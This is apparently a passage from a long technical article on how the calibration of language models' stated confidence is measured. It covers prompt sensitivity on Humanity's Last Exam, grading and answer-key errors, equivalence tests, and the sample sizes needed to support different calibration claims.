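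Han and colleagues then made one change to the prompt, asking the model to explain its confidence as well as its answer. o3's error fell from 24 to 9, while its accuracy hardly changed. With the new wording, o3 no longer stated confidences below 50%. But it still did not give the explanation the prompt asked for, so it is unclear why the change helped. The errors of the other three models stayed the same.

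The effect is larger than the differences between many neighbouring models on the HLE leaderboard. It also means a calibration score applies only to the prompt used to measure it. The same model may be calibrated differently when a user asks for its confidence in other words or as part of a longer task. Testing several prompts would show how much the score varies, but a developer who published only the best result would make the model look better calibrated than it is.

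### Confidences that bunch together

When language models state their confidence, they often repeat a few round numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. The model gave a confidence of exactly 95% more than half the time. The paper reports similar patterns on four datasets and with two models.

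On HLE, each bin holds 100 answers, so a larger group of answers with the same confidence is split across several bins. If a model reports 95% on 1,250 of 2,500 answers, those answers fill about twelve bins, and which ones share a bin depends on how the ties are ordered. If the model is right 95% of the time at that confidence, noise gives these bins an RMS error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for a single bin of all 1,250 answers. If more than 100 answers have a confidence of 100%, the order of the ties also determines which ones a script with the missing-bin bug would leave out.

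Bunching affects measures of discrimination too. Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a user rejects more of the least confident ones. When half the answers have the same confidence score, the curve has no data points between rejecting none of them and rejecting all of them. An analyst can draw a straight line across this gap or keep the curve flat until the next point. This choice alone moved one method, which measures agreement between repeated answers, from best to worst in the ranking.

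They recommend the flat version as fairer. They also suggest using token probabilities to spread out the confidences. If a model gives some probability to writing 90 and some to writing 95, the weighted average falls between the two. This improved the area under the accuracy-rejection curve by 2.3 points compared with ordinary stated confidence. However, it requires access to token probabilities and replaces the number users see with one they do not.

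### One answer or many

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Its confidence could therefore refer to the answer it has just given or to how often it answers the question correctly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case response calibration and the second capability calibration.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of its attempts at a question. Two ways of reporting confidence give these average squared errors:

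| Confidence reported | Error against each answer | Error against the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 0.24 |

Each is perfect for one target and poor for the other. Yang, Wu and colleagues prove that, for a confidence that stays the same across attempts, the two errors differ by the variance of the outcomes, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24:

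error against the success rate = expected error against each answer − variance of correctness.

Response calibration is needed to decide whether to trust a particular answer, while the success rate is needed to decide how many attempts to pay for. The researchers tested this by predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on the success rate had a mean squared error of 0.0005, compared with 0.154 for predictions based on knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was right.

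Their definition of capability calibration is stricter than the usual definition of calibration because it requires confidence to match the success rate on every question, not just on average among questions with the same confidence. A model that always solves half the questions, never solves the other half, and reports 50% on all of them is calibrated in the usual sense, but its capability error is 0.25. A poor result on this measure can therefore come from weak discrimination instead of miscalibration in the usual sense.

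Yang, Wu and colleagues estimated the success rate from 100 attempts at each question and asked the models how likely they were to answer it correctly. They compared the stated confidences with random ones:

| Model | GSM8K, stated | GSM8K, random | SimpleQA, stated | SimpleQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.044 | 0.312 | 0.274 | 0.313 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.046 | 0.314 | 0.467 | 0.311 |
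| gpt-oss-20b | 0.025 | 0.320 | 0.189 | 0.301 |

GSM8K is easy for these models, so a model can score well by stating high confidence on every answer. SimpleQA contains hard factual questions, and Qwen3-8B did worse on it than random numbers. Recalibration reduced its error on SimpleQA from 0.467 to 0.027, but most of that gain probably came from lowering its confidence on every answer.

The HLE leaderboard uses one response per question, so it measures response calibration. Measuring success rates as Yang, Wu and colleagues did would take 250,000 responses per model. Some software lets a tester run each question several times. However, until December 2025, the Inspect Evals version of HLE did not combine confidences across repeated runs, which made its calibration error unreliable in those cases.

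### Grouping answers by meaning

When confidence is measured as the share of sampled answers that agree, the tester has to decide which answers count as the same. This is straightforward for multiple choice, but free-text answers can express the same meaning in different words. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to group answers by meaning before counting them.

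The grouping can change the confidence considerably. Suppose four of ten answers are "Paris", three are "Paris, France" and three are "Lyon". The confidence is 70% if the judge treats "Paris" and "Paris, France" as the same answer, and 40% if it doesn't.

Using the same set of samples to choose the most common answer and to measure its frequency biases that frequency upward. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one will make up about 62% of ten samples on average, although its true probability is 50%. Wang and colleagues correct this by choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its frequency in another. If the first set picks an answer that is not really the most common, the held-out frequency tends to underestimate how often the model gives its most common answer. Wang and colleagues show that this downward bias is smaller than the upward one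 when the model's top two answers are almost equally likely, but not when the gap between them is somewhat wider.

The paper tests five commercial models on HLE and two other benchmarks. For most combinations of model and benchmark, the held-out frequency had a lower ECE than stated confidence. The two methods evaluate different confidences, so a lower error does not make one a better measuring tool, although the paper presents it as an advantage of the evaluation method. Users who see the stated confidence need to know its error, even if sampling would have produced a better number.

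Agreement also differs from correctness. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model can give the same wrong answer every time, which results in 100% confidence and 0% accuracy.

### Mistakes by the judge and in the answer key

All these measures depend on knowing which answers are right. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and the judge accepts a share s of right answers and rejects a share r of wrong ones. The accuracy that the judge reports is then, on average,

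a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − r).

If s and r are both 95%, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 86%, and a true accuracy of 10% is measured as 14%. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look four points overconfident at 90% confidence and four points underconfident at 10%. Adding questions would not reduce this error, and an interval based only on the number of questions would not account for it.

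A tester who knows s and r can reverse the formula. In practice, the tester has to estimate these rates by having people check some of the judge's decisions, and the rates may differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using the same estimates for two models can make the worse one appear better, with high apparent confidence. For example, suppose model A's true accuracy is 50% and model B's is 48%. If the judge rejects 95% of A's wrong answers but only 85% of B's, correcting B's score with A's rates gives B an accuracy of about 54%. B then appears more accurate than A, and its overconfidence appears about six points smaller than it is.

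HLE's judge reads the whole response, including the explanation and the stated confidence. If the judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when the explanation sounds confident, its mistakes will hide some of the model's overconfidence. Scale Labs acknowledges that different judges and prompts could produce small differences in borderline cases, and encourages testers to document which judge and prompt they used.

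The answer key is a larger source of uncertainty. Phan and colleagues recruited students from top US universities to solve samples of 200 questions, then discussed any errors the students flagged with the people who wrote the questions. They estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set. For a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18% when several reviewers examined each question, and 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

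Disagreement does not always mean that the key is wrong, but suppose it does, so that 15.4% of the reference answers are wrong, and suppose a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, only 76% of its answers will match the key, so it will look 14 points overconfident. Under the same assumptions, the top model on the leaderboard would have an accuracy of about 65% instead of 54.8%, and errors in the key might account for about 10 of its 39 points of calibration error. A developer who trained a model's confidence to match its accuracy on the flawed key would make it underconfident relative to its true accuracy.

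The benchmark's organizers maintain a corrected version called HLE-Rolling. The September 2026 release fixed errors that reviewers found and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. The corrections should reduce apparent overconfidence, while the harder questions should increase it for any model that does not lower its confidence to match. A change in a model's score between the two versions could therefore come from the corrections or from the harder questions.

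## What evidence would support a claim that a model is calibrated

Suppose a developer measures an ECE of two points on a benchmark and announces that its model is calibrated. The announcement follows from the measurement only if several other things are true:

1. The benchmark questions resemble the questions that users will ask.
2. The confidence tested is the one that users receive.
3. The grading is accurate.
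4. The true error, and not just the estimate, is below a stated limit.
5. That limit is small enough for the decisions that users will make.
6. The result holds across subjects and confidence levels.
7. The model, prompt and settings have not changed since the test.

Any of these can be false while the measured error stays at two points.

### The questions, the confidence and the grading

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that the data used to validate a model should represent the patients and setting the model is meant for, including how common the outcome is and how doctors take the measurements.

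The mix of questions matters in the same way for a language model. The earlier model reports 70% confidence on everything and is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, its calibration error is zero. If four out of five users ask about chemistry, its accuracy is 58% and it is 12 points overconfident. For a chemist who asks only chemistry questions, it is 20 points overconfident. The developer therefore needs a sample of questions from the intended use, and separate results for each important subject.

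The test also has to measure the same kind of confidence that users see. Testing token probabilities does not show whether the confidence a product states to users is calibrated, and a small change to the prompt can change the calibration error by many points. The safest approach is to send the test questions through the product itself.

A developer who recalibrates the model needs fresh data to test its calibration. One common method replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. The binned error is then zero by construction if it is measured on the same answers and bins. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by splitting 50,000 ImageNet images into 20,000 to fit the recalibration, 5,000 to choose the bins and 25,000 to measure the error.

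They also propose a recalibration method whose true error can be measured because it outputs only B different values. The method fits a smooth correction, sorts the corrected confidences into B bins, and reports the average corrected value of each bin. The number of answers needed to bring the error down to about ε is proportional to B + 1/ε², compared with B/ε² for reporting each bin's observed accuracy. With ten bins and an ε of 0.05, that is 410 answers compared with 4,000, ignoring constants.

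Grading errors use up part of the developer's limit on calibration error. A judge that is right 95% of the time makes a calibrated model look four points overconfident at 90% confidence. If the limit is five points, only one point is left for sampling noise and real miscalibration. The developer can have experts check a sample of the grades and correct for the mistakes, but the final interval should include the uncertainty of that correction.

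### Why passing an ordinary test is weak evidence

A result supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. With 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated model passes the ten-group Hosmer-Lemeshow test 95% of the time, and a model that is five points overconfident passes 83% of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability that the model is calibrated from 50% to only 53%. With 1,040 questions, the overconfident model passes 20% of the time, so a pass raises that probability to 83%.

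Passing a calibration test can be some evidence of calibration, but only if the test had high power, which the p-value does not show. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, point out that a test with calibration as its null hypothesis can only reject calibration. Even so, *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and bleeding, accepts a model as well calibrated if p > 0.05 on the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. Of its 17 models for predicting death, 13 meet that standard.

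Adding a tolerance does not fix this if the null hypothesis is still that the model is acceptably calibrated. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) designs pass/fail checks for systems such as robots and weather forecasters, which predict quantities rather than give answers that are right or wrong. He argues that a deployment specification needs a verdict, not just a score that looks good. His checks can be set to ignore deviations below a tolerance and to reject only overconfidence, which suits cases where excess caution does no harm. But like the modified test of Nattino and colleagues, they will usually pass a system tested on very few cases.

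### An interval that touches zero

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that if the confidence interval for a model's calibration error includes zero, the provider can argue that the model is "indistinguishable from being calibrated", based on the given test data.

Their interval starts from an estimate of the squared error. Within each bin, they multiply the residuals (outcome minus confidence) of every pair of different answers:

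T = (1/n) Σ_b [1/(n_b − 1)] Σ_{i≠j in b} (Y_i − f(X_i))(Y_j − f(X_j)).

As with rankECE, the average product equals the square of the real gap, with no noise added. Suppose a bin holds three answers at 80% confidence, two right and one wrong. The residuals are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. Their pairwise products add up to −0.56 when each pair counts in both orders, so T is −0.56/(2 × 3) ≈ −0.093. The correction by Kumar and colleagues gives the same value here.

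Building an interval around T is difficult because chance affects T less when the real gaps are near zero. Suppose chance raises a bin's observed gap by one percentage point. If the real gap is zero, the squared gap rises from 0 to 0.0001. If the real gap is five points, it rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036, an increase 11 times as large. With a fixed number of bins, the chance error in T therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a calibrated model but only 1/√n for a miscalibrated one.

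Sun and colleagues deal with this in two steps. First, they compute an interval that would be right for a miscalibrated model and adjust it so that it contains no negative values. Then they include zero only if T is small enough to be the noise of a calibrated model. The interval therefore includes zero only when an ordinary test fails to reject perfect calibration.

Their own results show how little we can infer from that about the size of the error. The image classifiers in this table were recalibrated with temperature scaling, a standard method, and tested on CIFAR-10. The last row shows a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data.

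| Model | Estimated RMS error | Confidence interval | Includes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet40 | 1.05% | 0 to 2.34% | yes |
| ResNet110 | 1.83% | 0 to 2.86% | no |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2.76% | 1.80% to 3.64% | no |
| Alzheimer's model | 4.52% | 0 to 8.27% | yes |

A provider could call the Alzheimer's model indistinguishable from calibrated, but not the WideResNet, because the interval for the WideResNet's error excludes zero, even though it includes values arbitrarily close to zero. Yet the WideResNet's error is probably below four points, while the Alzheimer's model's error could be as large as eight.

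The suggestion is true of the data, but it favors providers that collect less data, because a smaller test makes it easier to satisfy. The upper end of the interval is much better evidence, because more data usually lowers it for a calibrated model, and a small test can make it look good only by luck.

The method used to compute the interval also matters. Many researchers use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test answers with replacement and recomputes the error each time. In simulations with 100 answers, Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true error 90% of the time contained it much less often when the error was small. One reason is that resamples contain duplicates. An answer paired with its own copy contributes a squared residual, which is never negative, so the resampled errors are too high. For the Alzheimer's model, the bootstrap interval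 ran from 2.97% to 11.30%. It excluded zero, so someone using the bootstrap would draw the opposite conclusion from someone using the other method on the same data.

They suggest using their method directly on a language model's stated confidence. But the theory assumes that confidences cover the whole range and that the gap changes gradually, whereas stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. The cutoff for including zero also allows for noise in every bin, even the empty ones, so it would include zero too readily for such a model. If the model states only a few values, the developer can test each one separately.

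### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses by taking as its null that the error is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance. The model passes only if the data reject this null, so too little data leads to failure.

For a single bin, the tester runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One null hypothesis is that the model is overconfident by at least the margin, and the other is that it is underconfident by at least the margin. The tester must reject both, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely within the margin.

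Suppose a bin has a mean confidence of 80% and an observed accuracy of 79%, and the margin is five points:

| Answers | 90% interval for accuracy minus confidence | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.7 to +5.7 points | passes | fails |
| 1,000 | −3.1 to +1.1 points | passes | passes |

With fewer than about 174 answers, the bin would fail even if its accuracy were exactly 80%.

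A claim about the whole confidence scale needs every bin to pass. Suppose the developer declares ten bins and wants a perfectly calibrated model to have an 80% chance of passing all ten. Each bin must then pass with probability 0.8^(1/10), or 97.8%. The number of answers per bin is

n = p(1 − p) × ((1.645 + 2.29)/margin)²,

where 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 2.29 from the 97.8%. For accuracy near 80% and a margin of five points, that is 0.16 × (3.935/0.05)², or about 990 answers per bin and 9,900 in all. At 95% confidence, a five-point margin would be too generous, since it would allow twice as many wrong answers as the model admits to. A one-point margin there takes about 7,400 answers in that bin alone.

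The ten tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the model must pass in every bin. A correction is usually needed when one lucky success among the ten would be enough. If one bin's error is at or beyond the margin, that bin passes at most 5% of the time, so the model can't pass more often than that. Using ten bins requires a larger sample, because each bin has to pass more reliably for the model to pass all ten.

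A pass is strong evidence that a model is calibrated, because a calibrated model passes 80% of the time and a model with any bin off by five points or more passes at most 5% of the time. Someone who considered the two equally likely before the test should be at least 94% confident after a pass that the model is calibrated.

The 9,900 answers are enough only under favourable conditions. A model that is two points overconfident in every bin is well inside the margin, but it would pass only about 7% of the time. It would need about 24,000 answers to have an 80% chance of passing. The 9,900 figure also assumes that the model uses all ten bins equally often. If it reports about 60% confidence in only 1% of its answers, filling that bin takes nearly 150,000 questions. The developer could merge rare values into one bin or leave them out of the claim, as long as it specifies this in the plan before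 the test. Repeated answers to the same question provide less evidence than answers to new questions.

A pass in all ten bins shows that the average gap in each bin is within five points, but the gap at individual confidence values could be larger, because errors can cancel inside a bin. With enough data, the crossing model would pass in the bin from 80% to 90% for this reason. If the model reports only ten distinct values, one per bin, the average gap in each bin is the same as the gap at that bin's value.

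For continuous confidences, the developer can also assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues use this assumption to build a band that contains the whole calibration curve with 95% probability. In any run of answers with neighbouring confidences, the assumption implies that accuracy at the lowest confidence cannot exceed the run's average accuracy. An upper limit for the average is therefore also an upper limit at that confidence and every lower one. Similarly, a lower limit for the average is also a lower limit at the run's highest confidence and every higher one. The band combines the tightest limits from all possible runs, after adjusting for the number of runs.

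A model passes their version of an equivalence test if the band stays within the margin of the diagonal. They write that the band needs at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow, though it is narrower near 0% and 100%. If its upper and lower limits cross, the data contradict the assumption. In an example on low birth weight, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test clearly rejected a model even though the band contained the diagonal everywhere and was narrow at the low predicted risks that mattered most.

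Small changes to an input can also change a model's confidence. *CalCErt* (2026) tries to account for this in medical image classifiers. Its upper limit on the calibration error in each bin is the sum of the measured gap between confidence and accuracy, an allowance for sampling noise, and an allowance for how far small changes to the image could shift the confidence. The last term relies on an approximate calculation of the model's sensitivity, so "certified" overstates what the method supports. Language models have no obvious equivalent of a small change to an image, so testing several wordings of each prompt is more practical.

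### How to choose the margin

The margin for calibration error should depend on the decisions that users make. Suppose a company can pay an expert $10 to check an answer, and an unchecked wrong answer costs it $100. It should skip the check when the chance of an error is below 10%, so it accepts answers with more than 90% confidence. If only 85% of the answers just above that threshold are right, each one costs the company $15 on average, which is $5 more than a check. In general, if a wrong answer costs more than a check, trusting a confidence that is off by m loses at most m times the cost of a wrong answer, per answer.

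With a five-point margin, this company risks $5 per answer. If a wrong answer cost $10,000 and a check cost $100, the threshold would be 99%, and the company would lose $500 per answer from a five-point error. A margin that is harmless in one use can therefore cause large losses in another, so a developer who doesn't know how the model will be used can't choose one margin for everybody.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by reporting the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, did this with more than 11,000 paired trials. It reported the smallest margin at which both one-sided tests would reject, rather than fixing a margin and announcing a pass. For a single calibration bin, that margin is the size of the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors, or 3.1 points in the example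 with 1,000 answers. Each user can compare this number with the gap they can tolerate for their own decision. For several bins, the developer would report the largest of these numbers.

### What clinical researchers ask for

Clinical research has a precedent for planning such tests. Riley and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how precisely they want to estimate each performance measure, then calculate how many patients they need. The calculation uses the expected event rate, the spread of predictions, and the model's expected performance.

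Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. To get a 95% interval of width 0.3 for the calibration slope, a study needs 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. Measuring discrimination to the chosen precision needs only 347 patients. If the slope's interval ran from 0.85 to 1.15 and the intercept were zero, events given a 90% probability would happen between about 87% and 93% of the time.

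That range holds only if the errors follow the simple two-number pattern. To see how much the full calibration curve could vary, they simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model at several sizes:

| Patients | Spread of the curves in most regions |
|---|---|
| 233 (about 100 events) | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 (about 200 events) | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 5 to 10 points |

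They consider 949 a sensible target, since more than doubling the sample brings a fairly small improvement. If measuring the whole curve precisely is impractical, they ask for precision at least around the thresholds where doctors make decisions. They aim for a precise estimate and don't set a margin that the model must meet, which is one reason their plan needs far fewer cases than the ten-bin equivalence test.

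*External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort*, a 2026 study, followed this guidance by choosing interval widths for its calibration measures and checking whether its existing sample was large enough. Language model testers could do the same, because most benchmarks also have a fixed size. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions. Divided equally among ten bins with accuracy near 50%, they could support a margin of about 12 points per bin, with the same 80% chance that a calibrated model passes. The benchmark is too small to show that a model is within five points at every confidence level, even with a perfect answer key.

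The covid-19 model also shows why a good calibration result goes out of date. In a validation with 8,239 patients from London, its calibration slope was 0.96 (interval 0.91 to 1.01). Riley and colleagues still call for a new validation because vaccines and other interventions have since changed patients' risks. A language model product can change faster, because its developer may replace the underlying model, the system prompt or the default amount of reasoning without changing the product's name.

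### Standards and regulators

Medical researchers who follow TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, are already expected to report calibration and explain how they arrived at their sample size. TRIPOD does not set a maximum error.

For AI systems in general, the closest document appears to be ISO/IEC TS 25223, a planned international specification with "guidance and requirements" for quantifying uncertainty. The outline published by BSI, the British standards body, lists clauses on terminology, applications, methods and requirements, but no limit on calibration error. The ISO/IEC project entered its preparatory stage in August 2024 and is still listed as an approved work item. Until a standard or a regulator defines the test, a developer who calls a model calibrated can choose the metric, the bins and the margin.

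### Claims from weakest to strongest

The word "calibrated" covers claims that need very different amounts of evidence. The numbers below assume independent answers, accuracy near 80% (except in the third row) and a 5% significance level. The number in the first row gives an 80% chance of detecting the error, and those in the other rows give a good model an 80% chance of passing.

| Claim | Answers needed | Other evidence needed |
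|---|---|---|
| "We detected no average overconfidence above 5 points on this benchmark" | 500 | The test's power |
| "Average confidence is within 5 points of accuracy on questions like these" | 550 | Equivalence test, description of the questions |
| "At most 10% of answers with 90% confidence or more are wrong" | 200 above the threshold, if 5% are really wrong | Threshold fixed in advance |
| "The average gap over the model's ten confidence values is at most 5 points" | 5,400 | Upper bound on the error |
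| "Each of the ten values is within 5 points" | 9,900 | Equivalence test for each value |
| "Calibrated within 5 points in this use" | 64,500 for five subjects | Questions from real use, checked grading, subject results, monitoring |

The last figure requires all ten values to pass in each of the five subjects, which makes 50 tests with about 1,290 answers each.

All of these claims need a plan written before the test. It should specify the questions, prompt, settings, grading, bins and margin, and how to handle answers without a confidence. Otherwise the developer can choose among the results afterwards, as Henzi and colleagues showed for the grouping in the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. A low estimate from a method that tends to underestimate calibration error, such as V-ECE, does not count as an upper bound in any row.

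For each question, the developer should also release the model's confidence, the grade, the subject, and which other questions share its source. Other researchers could then try different bins, recompute the intervals and find mistakes in the code. These data would have settled whether the published scores for Humanity's Last Exam leave out the most confident answers. If releasing the questions would spoil the test, the developer can publish the confidences and grades without them and give an independent tester access to the rest.

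An ordinary p-value is unsuitable for monitoring a model after release, because someone who recalculates it every day will eventually get a false alarm. E-values avoid this problem. Henzi and colleagues explain that e-values from successive data can be multiplied, so evidence can accumulate for as long as the model is in use. Valentin uses this kind of monitor for a robot's estimates of its position.

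Suppose a model reports 80% confidence, its accuracy falls to 75%, and the sceptic bets on 75%. The e-value then grows by about 0.7% per answer and reaches the alarm level of 20 after roughly 400 graded answers. If accuracy falls to 70% and the sceptic bets on 70%, the alarm takes about 110 answers. But someone has to grade those answers, and users often don't find out whether an answer was right. The absence of an alarm also doesn't establish that the model is still calibrated, so the developer should repeat the equivalence test after every major change.

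### The cost of the evidence

A developer could object that this is too expensive. Running 64,500 questions through a model costs little compared with collecting questions that represent the use, writing reliable reference answers and checking the grading. Much of that work may need to be repeated when the next model comes out a few months later. Ciosek and colleagues found that a tight certified bound can take millions of answers if the confidences vary continuously.

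The objection is right about the strongest claim, but a developer can make a weaker one. Showing only that average confidence is within five percentage points of accuracy in each of the five subjects takes about 4,300 answers instead of 64,500. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* found a similar reduction in clinical research, where measures based on a single decision threshold needed fewer patients than the 949 required for the calibration slope.

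A claim about the error rate among answers above a confidence threshold may also be closer to what users need. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, puts an upper bound on this error rate. It considers 100 thresholds and picks the one that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below a target. Because it searches 100 thresholds, it divides the 5% risk of a wrong guarantee equally among them. Choosing a threshold just because its observed error rate is acceptable would provide no guarantee.

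With one threshold fixed in advance, 10 wrong answers out of 200 give an upper limit of about 8% on the error rate. A hospital or a company can use this limit to judge how often it would be wrong if it accepted answers above the threshold without checking them. The limit doesn't show that the model is calibrated, since a model that reports 99% confidence and is right 95% of the time could get the same result.
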